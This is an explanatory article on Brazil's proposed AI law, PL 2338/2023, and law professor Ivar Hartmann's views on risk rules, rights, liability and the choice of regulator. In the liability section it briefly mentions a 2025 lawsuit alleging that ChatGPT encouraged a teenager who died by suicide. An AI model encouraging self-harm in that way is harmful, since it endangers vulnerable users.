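# Ivar Hartmann on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

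## The bill and what Hartmann has said about it

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to human life and fundamental rights, and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. In early November 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, so Brazil had no general AI law yet.

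Ivar Hartmann is an associate professor of law at Insper, a university in São Paulo, and works on the regulation of new technologies. He has published on facial recognition in public security, algorithmic advertising, and when in a technology's life the law should step in. In 2022 he testified before the experts who later drafted the bill, and in 2024 he gave his opinion of the bill.

Hartmann's 2022 testimony was about an earlier bill, PL 21/2020. His 2024 comments were about PL 2338/2023, but the Senate later changed that bill before voting on it, and the Chamber may change it again.

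### From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

Eduardo Bismarck, a member of the Chamber, wrote PL 21/2020. According to its official description, the bill would establish "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI in Brazil. Senator Eduardo Gomes, later the Senate's rapporteur on AI (the legislator who studies a bill and proposes the version colleagues vote on), reproduces that description in *Complementação de Voto*. The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 and sent it to the Senate, where Senator Styvenson Valentim had proposed one bill on principles for the use of AI and another on a national AI policy, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had proposed one on ethical guidelines. Judging by their titles, all of these bills dealt more with principles and policy than with specific duties.

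According to Senate records, the Senate's president created the Commission of Jurists, a body of legal experts, through Act No. 4 of 2022 to draft a replacement for the legislation already before the Senate. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur.

The Commission held its first public hearing on 28 April 2022. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Villas Bôas Cueva asked the speakers whether a law needed to define AI at all. He also asked whether it should regulate the technology from its conception or only the risks that automated decisions pose to individuals, and what part a legislator could play while the technology was still developing. He announced further sessions for the next day and for 12 and 13 May, on subjects that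 included explainability and civil liability.

Several speakers criticized PL 21/2020 that day. Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, a researcher at the University of Brasília, went through it article by article. She thought no AI system could satisfy its principle of "pursuit of neutrality". The bill also left out explainability, which she said lets people question and contest an AI system's decisions, and it called for a risk-based approach without naming anyone to classify the risks. José Renato Laranjeira objected that transparency would apply only where a system affected fundamental rights, whereas Brazil's data protection law also covers a person's interests. Mendes asked what in the pending bills was concrete enough to reduce risk.

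Other speakers took different views. Fabro Steibel, director of the Institute for Technology and Society, thought that PL 21/2020 paid close attention to risk but perhaps left out innovation. Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer, wanted the new law limited to principles and advised against spelling out rights in detail. Few of the speakers the Commission heard seemed content with the older bill, but they did not agree on what was wrong with it.

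(Anyone who consults Senado Federal's transcript will meet a "PL 2.120" in some of these remarks. This appears to be a mishearing of PL 21/20, whose digits run together in speech.)

The Commission produced a draft in 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the new bill in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion piece on a regional news site, describes the bill as reflecting the Commission's views. It also reports that on 15 August the Senate agreed to set up a temporary committee to examine the AI bills. The committee considered PL 2338/2023 jointly with seven other bills, including PL 21/2020, and Gomes was its rapporteur.

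### The Senate vote and the wait in the Chamber

Brasil de Fato (2024), a Brazilian news outlet, reported that the full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments. The harder bargaining had taken place in the committee, where government and opposition disagreed over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, the two sides reached an agreement, and on 5 December the committee passed the bill by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts that does not record individual votes. Brasil de Fato reported that the full Senate approved an urgency motion the same day, which allowed the vote on the 10th.

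Senators were still proposing changes on the day of the plenary vote, when amendments 243 and 244 arrived. Senado Federal's log of the bill lists the committee's version as amendment 199, and also records a request from the leadership of the Liberal Party (PL) for a separate vote on amendment 229. So the approved text differs from the bill that Pacheco had introduced nineteen months earlier.

In March 2025, the Senate sent the approved text to the Chamber, where it went to a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Shortly before the committee began, Canziani promised a more technical and pluralistic debate that would include developers and industry representatives, in an interview with the political news site Congresso em Foco (2025).

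The committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that analysed what the outside speakers said. It also held a seminar in Fortaleza, in the north-east, on 24 November. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), legislative consultants to the Chamber, summarised the seminar in *Informação Técnica* and wrote a similar summary of the 16 September hearing.

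On 8 December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill on who should supervise AI. It would establish the SIA, the network of regulators that PL 2338/2023 also provides for. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a document from the Brazilian bar institute IAB Nacional, describes the SIA as a structure led by the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

The Chamber had planned to vote on PL 2338/2023 in May 2026 but did not. On 9 June Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote again. According to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, he said Ribeiro's report was still unfinished. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that he also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. The Senate's agreement matters because, under Brazil's constitution, a bill that the second house amends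 goes back to the house where it started, so the Senate would have the last word on anything the Chamber changed.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi, a news site for start-ups, complained in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum just as they had to adapt to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. According to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026), Congress's advisory council on the media debated the bill on 3 August, including whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for the material their tools use. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora covered him during the election campaign in *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo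 do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

The elections are over, and the bill has not visibly advanced. In *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, Caldero (2026) still treated it as pending in the Chamber on 5 November 2026, and there has been no news of a vote since.

### Hartmann's three statements

Hartmann's testimony of 28 April 2022 is his longest known statement on Brazilian AI legislation. He spoke by video, as the last of five speakers on a panel about models of regulation. The Commission had not yet drafted anything, so he discussed PL 21/2020. He told the Commission that he had "several reservations" about the bill. The first he gave was that it seemed to make Brazil choose between regulation by risk and regulation by rights, which worried him a good deal. Later, responding to Junquilho's point about neutrality, he said that anyone who talks of making an AI model neutral by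 law is admitting to not knowing much about what AI is or can do.

He spent most of his time on what a better law should contain, above all binding duties on companies and a specialised agency to enforce them. When Filipe Medon, a member of the Commission, asked what would be new in his approach to liability, Hartmann answered that he had no innovative proposal and was relaying the conclusions of a large literature. He made a similar remark about the suggestion that an AI agency could also advise other regulators. A phrase such as "Hartmann's proposals" therefore refers to ideas he recommended to the Commission, without claiming to have invented all of them.

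In April 2024, Hartmann praised the bill that came out of the Commission. The European Parliament had approved the EU AI Act, the European Union's risk-based regulation of AI, on 13 March, and Cordeiro's *De Bruxelas a Brasília*, published on Insper's website, discussed what that might mean for Brazil. It quotes Hartmann as saying that academics had generally considered the first version of the bill "disastrous". He called the new version "very good" because it drew heavily on the European law, contained definitions of AI and offered alternatives for regulating it.

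"Very good" is Hartmann's own judgement, while "disastrous" is his report of what other academics thought. The 2022 hearing only partly supports that report. Junquilho, Laranjeira and Hartmann all found serious gaps in PL 21/2020, but Junquilho responded by suggesting amendments, which people don't usually do for a bill they consider disastrous. Hartmann also used milder language in 2022.

His praise is also very general. It takes up three sentences in a university news article, and none of them mentions a particular provision. He doesn't say whether the new bill got liability or the choice of regulator right, although he had spoken about both in 2022. His testimony remains the best evidence of what he wanted on those subjects.

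The same article discusses an editorial that Hartmann wrote with Tito Rendas, the executive director of the Católica Global School of Law in Lisbon. The editorial, whose title begins *From Brussels to Brasília*, appeared in the June 2024 issue of the journal *GRUR International* and discusses what Brazil could take from the EU AI Act when it settles how copyright applies to generative AI. Like the interview, it deals with PL 2338/2023 as it stood before the Senate's vote. Hartmann and Rendas call the Brazilian text "timid" on how much developers must disclose about their training data, so Hartmann already wanted some changes in the spring of 2024, when he called the bill "very good".

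Both 2024 comments came months before the committee deal of 5 December and the last round of amendments, so they cannot count as approval of the text the Senate passed. No later statement by Hartmann on that text or on the Chamber's debate has been found, though newspaper archives or the speaker lists of the Chamber's hearings may contain one.

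## Risk categories, rights and binding duties

In his 2022 testimony, Hartmann's first reservation about PL 21/2020 was that it seemed to force a choice between regulating by risk and regulating by rights. Risk-based regulation places heavier duties on a company as its system becomes more dangerous, while rights-based regulation gives people enforceable claims against whoever uses the system, such as a claim to an explanation. Hartmann thought Brazil needed both and only had to decide how much of each to use.

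### Why he refused to choose between risk and rights

According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Hartmann argues that Brazil cannot give up rights, because its constitution and statutes already contain rights that apply when someone uses AI. These would still hold even if a new law created no rights. In his view, a new law would be useful for setting out how existing rights apply to AI.

Hartmann argued that rights alone would not be enough because risk is inherent in AI. A law that only granted rights would act mostly after the harm, when the victim goes to court, and he did not want Brazil to rely on compensation alone. He therefore asked for ex ante regulation, meaning duties that apply before any harm occurs, alongside some rules on liability.

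The point about existing rights is hard to dispute, but a legislator could accept it and still see no need for a new right to an explanation. The case for ex ante duties matters more, since PL 21/2020 largely lacked them. José Renato Laranjeira, on the same panel, proposed combining the two approaches by applying some rights to every AI system and adding duties for riskier ones. He pointed out that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, already works like this.

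### Why principles were not enough

Hartmann told the Commission that regulation of AI in Brazil was already late. He said AI had restricted fundamental rights in documented cases, and companies were investing enough in it to justify more than statements of principle. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist who spoke earlier that morning, also wanted regulation but worried about Brazil's pace, because other governments were still discussing their rules.

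Hartmann considered principles necessary but not sufficient. Governments and organisations had already published dozens of declarations on AI, and he complained that people sometimes say "governance" when they mean a rule without effect. He wanted concrete duties that would come in gradually, differ by sector, and require careful practices, not guaranteed results.

Hartmann worried most about what happens when the law leaves a gap, and his example was facial recognition. He cited a study he had worked on, published in the University of São Paulo's *Revista Digital de Direito Administrativo*, on how public bodies in several Latin American countries legally justified using the technology, especially in policing. The bodies pointed to a clause exempting public security from a law. The LGPD has such a clause. Hartmann objected that an exemption from one law's limits does not give permission to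 use the technology. He gave the Commission no figures for the number of countries or bodies, so his testimony is evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is.

Hartmann also gave the example of algorithmic advertising, where software decides who sees which advertisement. He cited an article in the journal *Direito Público*, which argued that this market already had documented problems and that the law could at least require companies to report periodically on the kinds of AI use they offer. Companies would not have to disclose source code or data, or change their practices. As Hartmann described it, the article makes a policy argument and does not test whether such reports would reduce harm.

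Hartmann also wanted companies to report how many decisions they make with AI and how many people those decisions affect. Legislators could then use the figures to improve the rules. The reporting duty is a fairly good answer to people who think it is too early to regulate, because it would supply the information they say is missing.

### Precaution and licensing

Hartmann said that companies in some sectors might need a licence before they put an AI system on the market, and he considered autonomous vehicles the most obvious case. Yet in the same speech he rejected the precautionary principle for AI. This principle allows the state to restrict an activity before science has established that it is harmful.

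Hartmann argued in a 2009 publication that the precautionary principle applies to new technologies only if they affect large ecosystems, or nature in the medium and long term, and that it does not cover technologies that affect groups of people. He told the Commission that applying the principle anyway would restrict rights in unpredictable and disproportionate ways, especially the rights of companies that develop and sell AI.

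Supporting licensing is compatible with objecting to precaution, even though licensing keeps a product off the road before it has hurt anyone. The danger that a car poses to pedestrians is well known, and lawyers usually call action against a known danger prevention, not precaution. A licensing rule can also state its conditions in advance, which addresses Hartmann's worry about unpredictable restrictions.

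His general rule is harder to defend because it depends on what a technology might harm, not on how uncertain, severe or irreversible the harm would be. He did not explain to the Commission why an uncertain danger to people should call for less caution than an uncertain danger to a forest. He also said that AI systems are unpredictable by design, which seems to be a reason for more caution.

The later bill's drafters did not follow him on this. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, the bill as Pacheco (2023) introduced it, listed precaution among its principles. Gomes kept it in a draft of late November 2024, although in the same document he distanced the bill from what he called Europe's precautionary approach.

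### Bialer's case for soft law

Ana Paula Bialer, who spoke just before Hartmann, wanted the state to begin with incentives. Companies would adopt codes of conduct, technical standards and certification, and the state would turn to commands only if self-regulation failed. The government could give the codes some force by making them a condition for public funding. She called this responsive regulation, and thought it would adapt to new technology better than rigid rules set in advance.

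She objected to detailed rights because people use AI for such different things. She said that developers of antibiotics and foods were already using it, and that the usual concerns about bias and discrimination have little to do with that work. She also noted that the LGPD already covers AI systems that use personal data.

Bialer wanted a law that took account of risk, but she did not want it to name whole sectors, activities or technologies as high-risk in advance. If a company's risk level depends only on its sector, it makes no difference whether the company has an internal oversight committee or has corrected the biases it found. She therefore cautioned the Commission about using the European proposal as its model.

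She cited the LGPD as evidence that soft law works. Businesses had begun to demand good data practices from one another, she said, before the data protection authority had enforced the law. This is plausible for companies that buy from each other, but it does not help much with Hartmann's facial recognition example, because a person scanned by a police camera is not a customer who can take their business elsewhere.

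Her point about safeguards is stronger, and the late-November draft partly accommodates it. Gomes lists high-risk uses in advance, but regulators may weigh a company's safeguards when adding new uses, and a company can petition them to treat its system as not high-risk. The draft also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the outcome.

### The approved text

The Senate chose a law with binding duties. Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a presentation on the approved text, and FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide from the industry federation of Minas Gerais, outline how it sorts AI systems:

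- **Excessive risk.** The bill bans these uses. They include inducing people to behave in ways that damage fundamental rights, ranking people for access to public policies, and autonomous weapons.
- **High risk.** The bill allows these uses under added duties. Examples are self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, hiring and dismissal, student admissions, control of electricity and water supplies, and decisions on who can get essential services.
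- **Low or minimal risk.** Most simple systems belong here and carry few duties.

The companies that develop, distribute or use a system classify it themselves before it goes on the market, and the authorities can revise the classification. The bill does not cover private non-commercial use, research and testing before release, or national defence. The defence exclusion is odd given the bill's ban on autonomous weapons, because the ban may then apply to little beyond policing and private security.

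Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Companies responsible for those systems must assess their impact, document and test them, reduce bias and define the level of human supervision. Penalties include warnings, fines and a ban on processing data.

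Much of this resembles the EU AI Act, which also bans some uses and imposes extra duties on a list of high-risk ones. The two lists cover many of the same fields, including education, employment and essential services. Hartmann had praised the European influence on the earlier version of the bill.

The Brazilian bill differs most clearly from the European act in its treatment of rights. FIEMG notes that the bill sets out its protections for affected people together, while the European act spreads them across many provisions. Article 86 of the European act also gives a right to an explanation for some high-risk decisions, so the difference is partly in layout. But the Brazilian bill makes rights more prominent, which fits Hartmann's view that a law should not regulate by risk alone.

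### What the Senate changed

Pacheco's bill of May 2023 gave anyone affected by an AI system a right to an explanation, normally within fifteen days, whatever the system's risk. It also let people contest any decision that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. By late November 2024, Gomes had limited the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems and left the regulator to set the deadlines.

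Luca Belli told the Commission in 2022 that a developer whose algorithm has 50,000 variables may be unable to explain its results, so a duty to explain them could be impossible to meet. Gomes's draft addresses this by tying these rights to the state of the technology. But the technical difficulty doesn't explain why the rights should depend on the risk category. FIEMG defends the limit on grounds of cost but concedes that a system outside the high-risk category can still affect someone significantly.

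Pacheco's bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but Gomes's draft did not. Under Gomes's draft, unless regulators counted lending as an essential service, someone refused a loan by an algorithm would have had to rely on the LGPD, which lets people request review of decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data.

The requirement for a preliminary assessment, in which a company works out its system's risk level, also became less strict. Pacheco required it for every system. Gomes made it a recommended practice, and the approved text requires it for generative AI, according to Câmara dos Deputados.

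Some changes made the bill stricter. Pacheco's text banned manipulation by subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by the state. Gomes added bans on autonomous weapons, systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime.

Other amendments lightened companies' internal duties. Senator Marcos Pontes, who had proposed an alternative text in December 2023, was among those who persuaded Gomes to drop the idea of a designated AI officer within each company. Gomes said his new version relied more on ex post regulation and much less on ex ante regulation. That is nearly the opposite of what Hartmann had asked for, but Gomes's description overstates the change, because the draft still requires companies to assess a high-risk system's impact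 before they release it.

The last big dispute was about social media. Gomes's late-November draft listed as high-risk the large-scale systems that recommend content to keep people online, if they could endanger freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. Opponents feared that rules on the "integrity of information" would lead to censorship. Gomes had already redefined the term as a support for free expression, but this was not enough. The federal prosecutors' association, ANPR (2024), reported that the version the committee approved on 5 December left social media algorithms off the high-risk list.

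The Senado Federal's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, helps to locate the change. Gomes filed one version on 3 December and another on 5 December, and their lists of accepted amendments differ only in number 157, by Senator Marcos Rogério. This may be the proposal in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, under which only a separate law could regulate the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. Article 77 of the approved text similarly puts online content moderation outside the bill. Four senators still voted against the bill on 10 December.

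### How the text compares with what Hartmann asked for

The approved text clearly meets Hartmann's demand for a law that combines risk rules with rights. It also contains the binding ex ante duties that he found missing in 2022, backed by penalties. The bill largely follows his preference for gradual, sector-specific rules too. Gomes's late-November draft has sector regulators define which uses in their field are high-risk and requires a transition period when they classify new ones.

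The bill offers less support for Hartmann's idea of prior licensing. It lists self-driving cars as high-risk, but that listing doesn't itself require a licence. Under the draft's rules on impact assessment, the company assesses its own system and shares the result with the authorities, but those rules don't require it to wait for permission.

The bill mostly omits the periodic reports Hartmann wanted. Impact assessments would give regulators information about individual systems, but not a regular count of automated decisions or the people they affect. Gomes at first rejected an amendment requiring public bodies to disclose more about their high-risk systems, arguing that such prescriptive rules did not suit a bill based more on principles. According to Senado Federal, he accepted part of it in December. The prospects are worse for algorithmic advertising because the December deal removed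 the bill's most direct rules on how platforms distribute content.

The late-November draft would fill the legal gap on facial recognition with an explicit rule. It bans real-time biometric identification in public spaces, except for criminal investigations with a judge's approval, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and the arrest of fugitives and others named in warrants. Gomes refused to delete the ban, citing the errors these systems make, particularly with marginalised groups. Hartmann had complained about the lack of a proper legal basis and had not asked for a ban, so a rule like this would answer his complaint. But it would still allow a great deal of surveillance, because finding one fugitive by camera means scanning everyone who walks past.

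## Liability and the choice of regulator

Hartmann wanted duties that apply before anyone is harmed, but AI systems will sometimes cause harm anyway, so the law must also decide who pays. Under fault-based liability, victims must prove that the company did something wrong. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that its system harmed them, and the company pays even if it was careful.

An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, would have made fault-based liability the norm for people who develop and operate AI. Hartmann proposed a system between fault-based and strict liability, but it relied on a regulator that Brazil didn't have.

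### Why he called strict liability alone the worst path

At the April hearing, Hartmann said that strict liability by itself would be "the worst path" (transcript in Senado Federal, *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial*, 2022). He argued that AI developers deliberately build systems whose decisions nobody can perfectly foresee, so some unpredictability remains even when they do their job well. In environmental law, by contrast, he said unpredictability is a residue that everyone would like to get rid of.

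Hartmann concluded that the law should impose obligations of means, which require careful practices, rather than obligations of result. Lawyers usually explain the difference with the example of a doctor, who has to treat a patient competently but doesn't have to cure them. Similarly, an AI company might have to test its model for bias, but one bad decision by the model wouldn't by itself put the company in breach.

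Unpredictability is a good reason not to demand perfect results from engineers, but it doesn't settle who should pay when things go wrong. People often cite it in defense of strict liability. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, perhaps nobody was at fault, and a fault-based rule leaves the victim with the loss while the company keeps the profits.

Hartmann's case for ex ante duties is a better argument against relying on liability alone. Liability works only if someone sues, and a person rejected by a hiring program may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

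### The exemption he described to Medon

Medon asked what would be new about liability and whether obligations of means would work in consumer cases. Hartmann replied that the law could give companies a choice. A company could adopt a set of specific good practices, and a public body would check that it had done so. If sued, the company would be exempt from strict liability but could still lose if the victim proved fault. A company could also choose not to adopt the practices and accept the risk of losing if sued.

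Hartmann credited this idea to existing literature and thought it would give companies much more legal certainty than they had in Brazil at the time.

He also wanted the exemption to cover consumers, although he acknowledged that they would make up most of the people affected by the regulation. Where AI was decisive in causing the harm, he thought a special law on AI should in some respects override Brazil's Consumer Protection Code. He pointed out that even now, strict liability does not apply automatically in every consumer case.

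A hypothetical case illustrates how the exemption would work. Two lenders, Alfa and Beta, use AI to decide who gets a loan, and both models wrongly treat people who have recently moved house as bad risks. Each lender rejects one qualified applicant, who loses a R$10,000 deposit on a flat. A public body has verified that Alfa tests its model every three months, keeps records of its data and has staff review disputed refusals. Beta has no verified practices.

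Beta's applicant has to prove the loss and that the model's mistake caused it. Beta then pays the R$10,000. Alfa's applicant has to prove the same things and also that Alfa was at fault, for example because its staff ignored a problem found in testing. If Alfa did everything properly, its applicant gets nothing.

The scheme therefore makes some victims worse off in exchange for better behaviour by companies. That could be worthwhile if verified lenders make far fewer mistakes, but Hartmann offered the Commission no evidence that they would. Alfa's applicant would also struggle to prove fault, since Alfa holds most of the evidence. The law could help by requiring verified companies to hand over their test records, but he didn't mention this.

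Verification is also difficult. Dora Kaufman, a professor at PUC-São Paulo who researches the social effects of AI, told the Commission that afternoon that AI systems change as they take in new data. A system that complies with the rules at launch may soon stop complying, so Alfa's exemption would be of little value unless someone kept checking compliance. Kaufman thought auditors could usefully examine the training data and the variables developers chose, but could not fully explain a system's results.

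It is also unclear how the exemption fits with the rest of Hartmann's testimony. In his speech he asked for binding duties, but the practices he described to Medon were optional. He may have wanted a compulsory minimum for everyone and stricter practices for companies seeking the exemption, but he didn't say so.

### The case for strict liability

The Commission held a separate panel on liability on 13 May. The four speakers criticised the fault-based rule in PL 21/2020 and were not responding to Hartmann, but much of what they said also applies to his scheme.

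Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, argued that AI had not opened a gap in Brazilian law, according to the transcript of that session, Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022). Article 927 of the Civil Code already imposes strict liability on activities that are riskier than normal, and the Consumer Protection Code also uses strict liability, with some peculiarities. He also objected to choosing one liability rule for every use of AI, which he compared to choosing one for every technique in medicine.

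Caitlin Mulholland, of PUC-Rio, said a fault-based rule would put too heavy a burden on victims because AI systems can be opaque. She suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds as further ways to pay them.

Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and law professor, said that if she had to choose one rule for the companies that make and supply self-driving cars or medical apps, she would choose strict liability. But she said a doctor who follows an app's advice would probably remain under fault-based liability, because the Consumer Protection Code makes an exception for independent professionals. Her example supports Hartmann's remark that strict liability has exceptions even in consumer law, but it doesn't support an exception for the company behind the app.

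Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, came closest to Hartmann's concerns. He wanted judges to distinguish a careful company from one that does nothing, and the law to reward diligence. But he would keep strict liability and reward only companies that exceed what the rules require. In the example above, Alfa would still have to pay its applicant, though possibly less than Beta would pay.

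Rosenvald's approach seems fairer to victims, since someone who loses R$10,000 has lost the same amount whether or not the lender was careful. Hartmann's offers companies a bigger reward for adopting the practices, which matters more if the practices are optional than if the law requires them, as PL 2338/2023 does for high-risk systems.

### What the bill says about liability

Pacheco's May 2023 bill tied liability to risk. Kaufman had told the Commission about a similar approach in a European Parliament resolution of October 2020. The Senate later dropped the bill's liability structure. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) quotes the articles that replaced it. The table compares both versions with Hartmann's scheme.

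| | Hartmann's scheme (2022) | Bill as introduced (2023) | Approved text (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Strict liability, unless a public body has verified the company's practices | Strict liability | Existing law decides, taking into account the system's autonomy and risk and who is involved |
| Other systems | The same rule | The law presumes fault, and the company must disprove it | The same rule as for high-risk systems |
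| Consumer cases | The exemption still applies | The Consumer Protection Code still applies | The Consumer Protection Code still applies |
| Good practices | Can remove strict liability | Can count as good faith when the regulator sets penalties | Do not remove strict liability |

The 2023 version also let companies escape liability if they proved they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. The same applied if the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond the company's control was the sole cause of the harm.

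The approved text has a different safeguard for victims. Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when how the system works makes proof excessively difficult. FIEMG says in its guide that the article "allows" judges to do this, but the wording that Mulholland quotes is mandatory. FIEMG also says that a system's risk category determines the type of liability. That was true of the 2023 version, but under the approved text risk is only one of the factors a court must consider.

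Mulholland calls the change a setback. She argues that the approved text mostly repeats existing law and leaves open how to prove that an algorithm caused harm and how to divide responsibility among the companies behind it. One of her examples is a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Even under strict liability, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answers caused the death, and Hartmann's scheme wouldn't change that.

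Her criticism is a little surprising, because in 2022 she told the Commission that the best course was to use Brazil's existing liability rules. But she also said that those rules pointed towards strict liability for AI, and the 2023 version had made this explicit for high-risk systems. The approved text leaves victims and companies to argue in court, case by case, over whether strict liability applies. This also gives companies less of the legal certainty that Hartmann wanted for them.

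In the lending example, Alfa and Beta would both have been strictly liable under the 2023 version, which listed credit scoring as high-risk. Under the approved text, their applicants would probably count as consumers. As Rosenvald explained, liability under the Consumer Protection Code requires a defect in the product or service, but not fault by the supplier. Alfa could cite its tests as evidence that its service met the expected standard, but verification wouldn't automatically exempt it from liability.

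The approved text contains part of what Hartmann's scheme needs. FIEMG notes that regulators could accredit specialised organisations to check whether companies follow the bill's governance rules. Congress would only have to add protection from strict liability for companies that pass such a check, which neither version of the bill provides.

### One agency or many

Hartmann didn't think any existing Brazilian regulator could verify companies' practices. He later conceded that a body not specialised in AI might do it, but he clearly preferred a new, independent agency that dealt only with AI.

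He gave the Commission two main reasons. The first was that agencies working separately could not deal with AI, because it is highly complex and cuts across many markets. The second was that expertise was scarce. He said that someone who works on tax law has to be able to read a company's accounts, and a lawyer who makes decisions about AI needs to know something about statistics and data science. He described a project in which law students had built a training dataset by hand and begun to see how such datasets become biased.

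The agency's advisory role makes the proposal more practical, because an agency that supports other regulators wouldn't need to know everything about medicine or electricity.

Bialer preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulator. She worried about the cost of a new agency and the difficulty of training its staff, and couldn't see how one body would find experts on health, electricity, telecommunications and the internet. Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, and Anvisa, the health regulator, could each have their own forum on AI.

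Kaufman agreed, arguing that anyone who regulates AI has to understand both the technology and the field where people use it. A health regulator already understands health, so it only needs a basic knowledge of AI, while a new AI agency would have to learn about every field.

The case for sector regulators is persuasive if a basic knowledge of AI is enough. Hartmann's point about expertise suggests it often isn't, especially when a regulator has to judge whether a company's tests are any good. If Brazil has few people who can do that, spreading them over a dozen agencies could leave each with almost nobody. But a central agency that knows little about medicine might miss the mistakes that matter most to patients, so central and sector regulators will probably have to share the work.

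José Renato Laranjeira proposed a central body to coordinate the sector regulators at the same hearing. He thought the data protection authority could do this, but warned that it would need considerable restructuring and that AI raises questions well beyond data protection.

Luca Belli, who had just told the Commission about China's approach, doubted that a law and an independent authority would be enough. He said Brazil already had both for data protection and looked like the European Union on paper, but the reality was very different. Developers also need someone to turn legal requirements into technical instructions. In China, a government think tank helps by producing tools to test and certify AI systems.

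Belli thought either a coordination system or a dedicated agency with members from different sectors would work better than the existing regulators, provided it had a large budget and many data scientists. He warned that it would have to pay them well, or Google and Facebook would hire them away two weeks later.

### How the SIA divides the work

Pacheco's 2023 bill left the government to name a central authority, which would coordinate with the sector regulators. The approved text names the ANPD, the data protection authority, and places it at the centre of the SIA.

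In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, which Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, the administrative lawyer Palma (2025) describes how the system would work. The ANPD would coordinate the SIA and issue general rules for every use of AI. Sector regulators would write specific rules for their own fields, within those general rules. Where no sector regulator exists, the ANPD would regulate AI alone, as the "residual" regulator.

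For example, the ANPD might set general requirements for assessing a system's impact, and Anvisa could adapt them to software that reads medical scans. An app that matches tenants with landlords would probably come directly under the ANPD, because rentals have no obvious regulator of their own.

Palma thinks Congress was right to avoid a "super agency". People use AI to monitor dams, analyse medical tests and control motorway traffic, and she believes no single authority could have the knowledge or money to regulate all this well. Sector regulators are also closer to their markets and can follow changes in technology more easily. She adds that companies might capture a single agency, so that it serves their interests. That is a real danger, but a sector regulator deals with the same few companies every day and may be just as easy to capture.

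Her argument is strongest against an agency that tries to do everything alone. Hartmann's agency would have helped other regulators, so his proposal is somewhat closer to the SIA than it first appears. Both have a central body that looks at AI as a whole, and under the approved text the ANPD should support the sector regulators. Palma also describes the ANPD as having technical and decision-making autonomy under the bill, which partly provides the independence Hartmann asked for.

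The main difference is that Hartmann's proposal has AI specialists decide and advise everyone else, while in the SIA the sector regulators take most of the specific decisions and the ANPD supports them. The ANPD is also an existing data protection authority rather than an agency created for AI. It could still build up the expertise he wanted, depending on whom it hires and how much money it gets.

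### What the Chamber and the government could change

The Chamber has not adopted its own version of the bill, so the Senate's division of powers still stands. Much of the debate is about where the ANPD's authority should end. The distinction between general and specific rules is unclear, and Palma notes that the bill sometimes lets the ANPD regulate matters that a sector regulator would normally handle. A bank could then receive different instructions from the ANPD and the Central Bank.

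To prevent this, Palma suggests that the regulators publish a shared agenda of the rules they plan to write, make some decisions jointly and have a procedure for settling conflicts. She would also treat the ANPD's "guidelines" as recommendations, so that only its general rules would bind other regulators. She proposes changing both the bill and the law on regulatory agencies to strengthen the ANPD's role as coordinator. These changes would make the SIA work more smoothly, but wouldn't turn it into the single agency that Hartmann recommended.

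The Chamber's leadership may not want to move toward Hartmann's position either. Kaufman supported her case for sector regulation by citing Canziani's report on PL 21/2020. Canziani was that bill's rapporteur in the Chamber and later became chair of the special committee on PL 2338/2023. She may have changed her mind since, but she started out closer to Kaufman and Bialer than to Hartmann.

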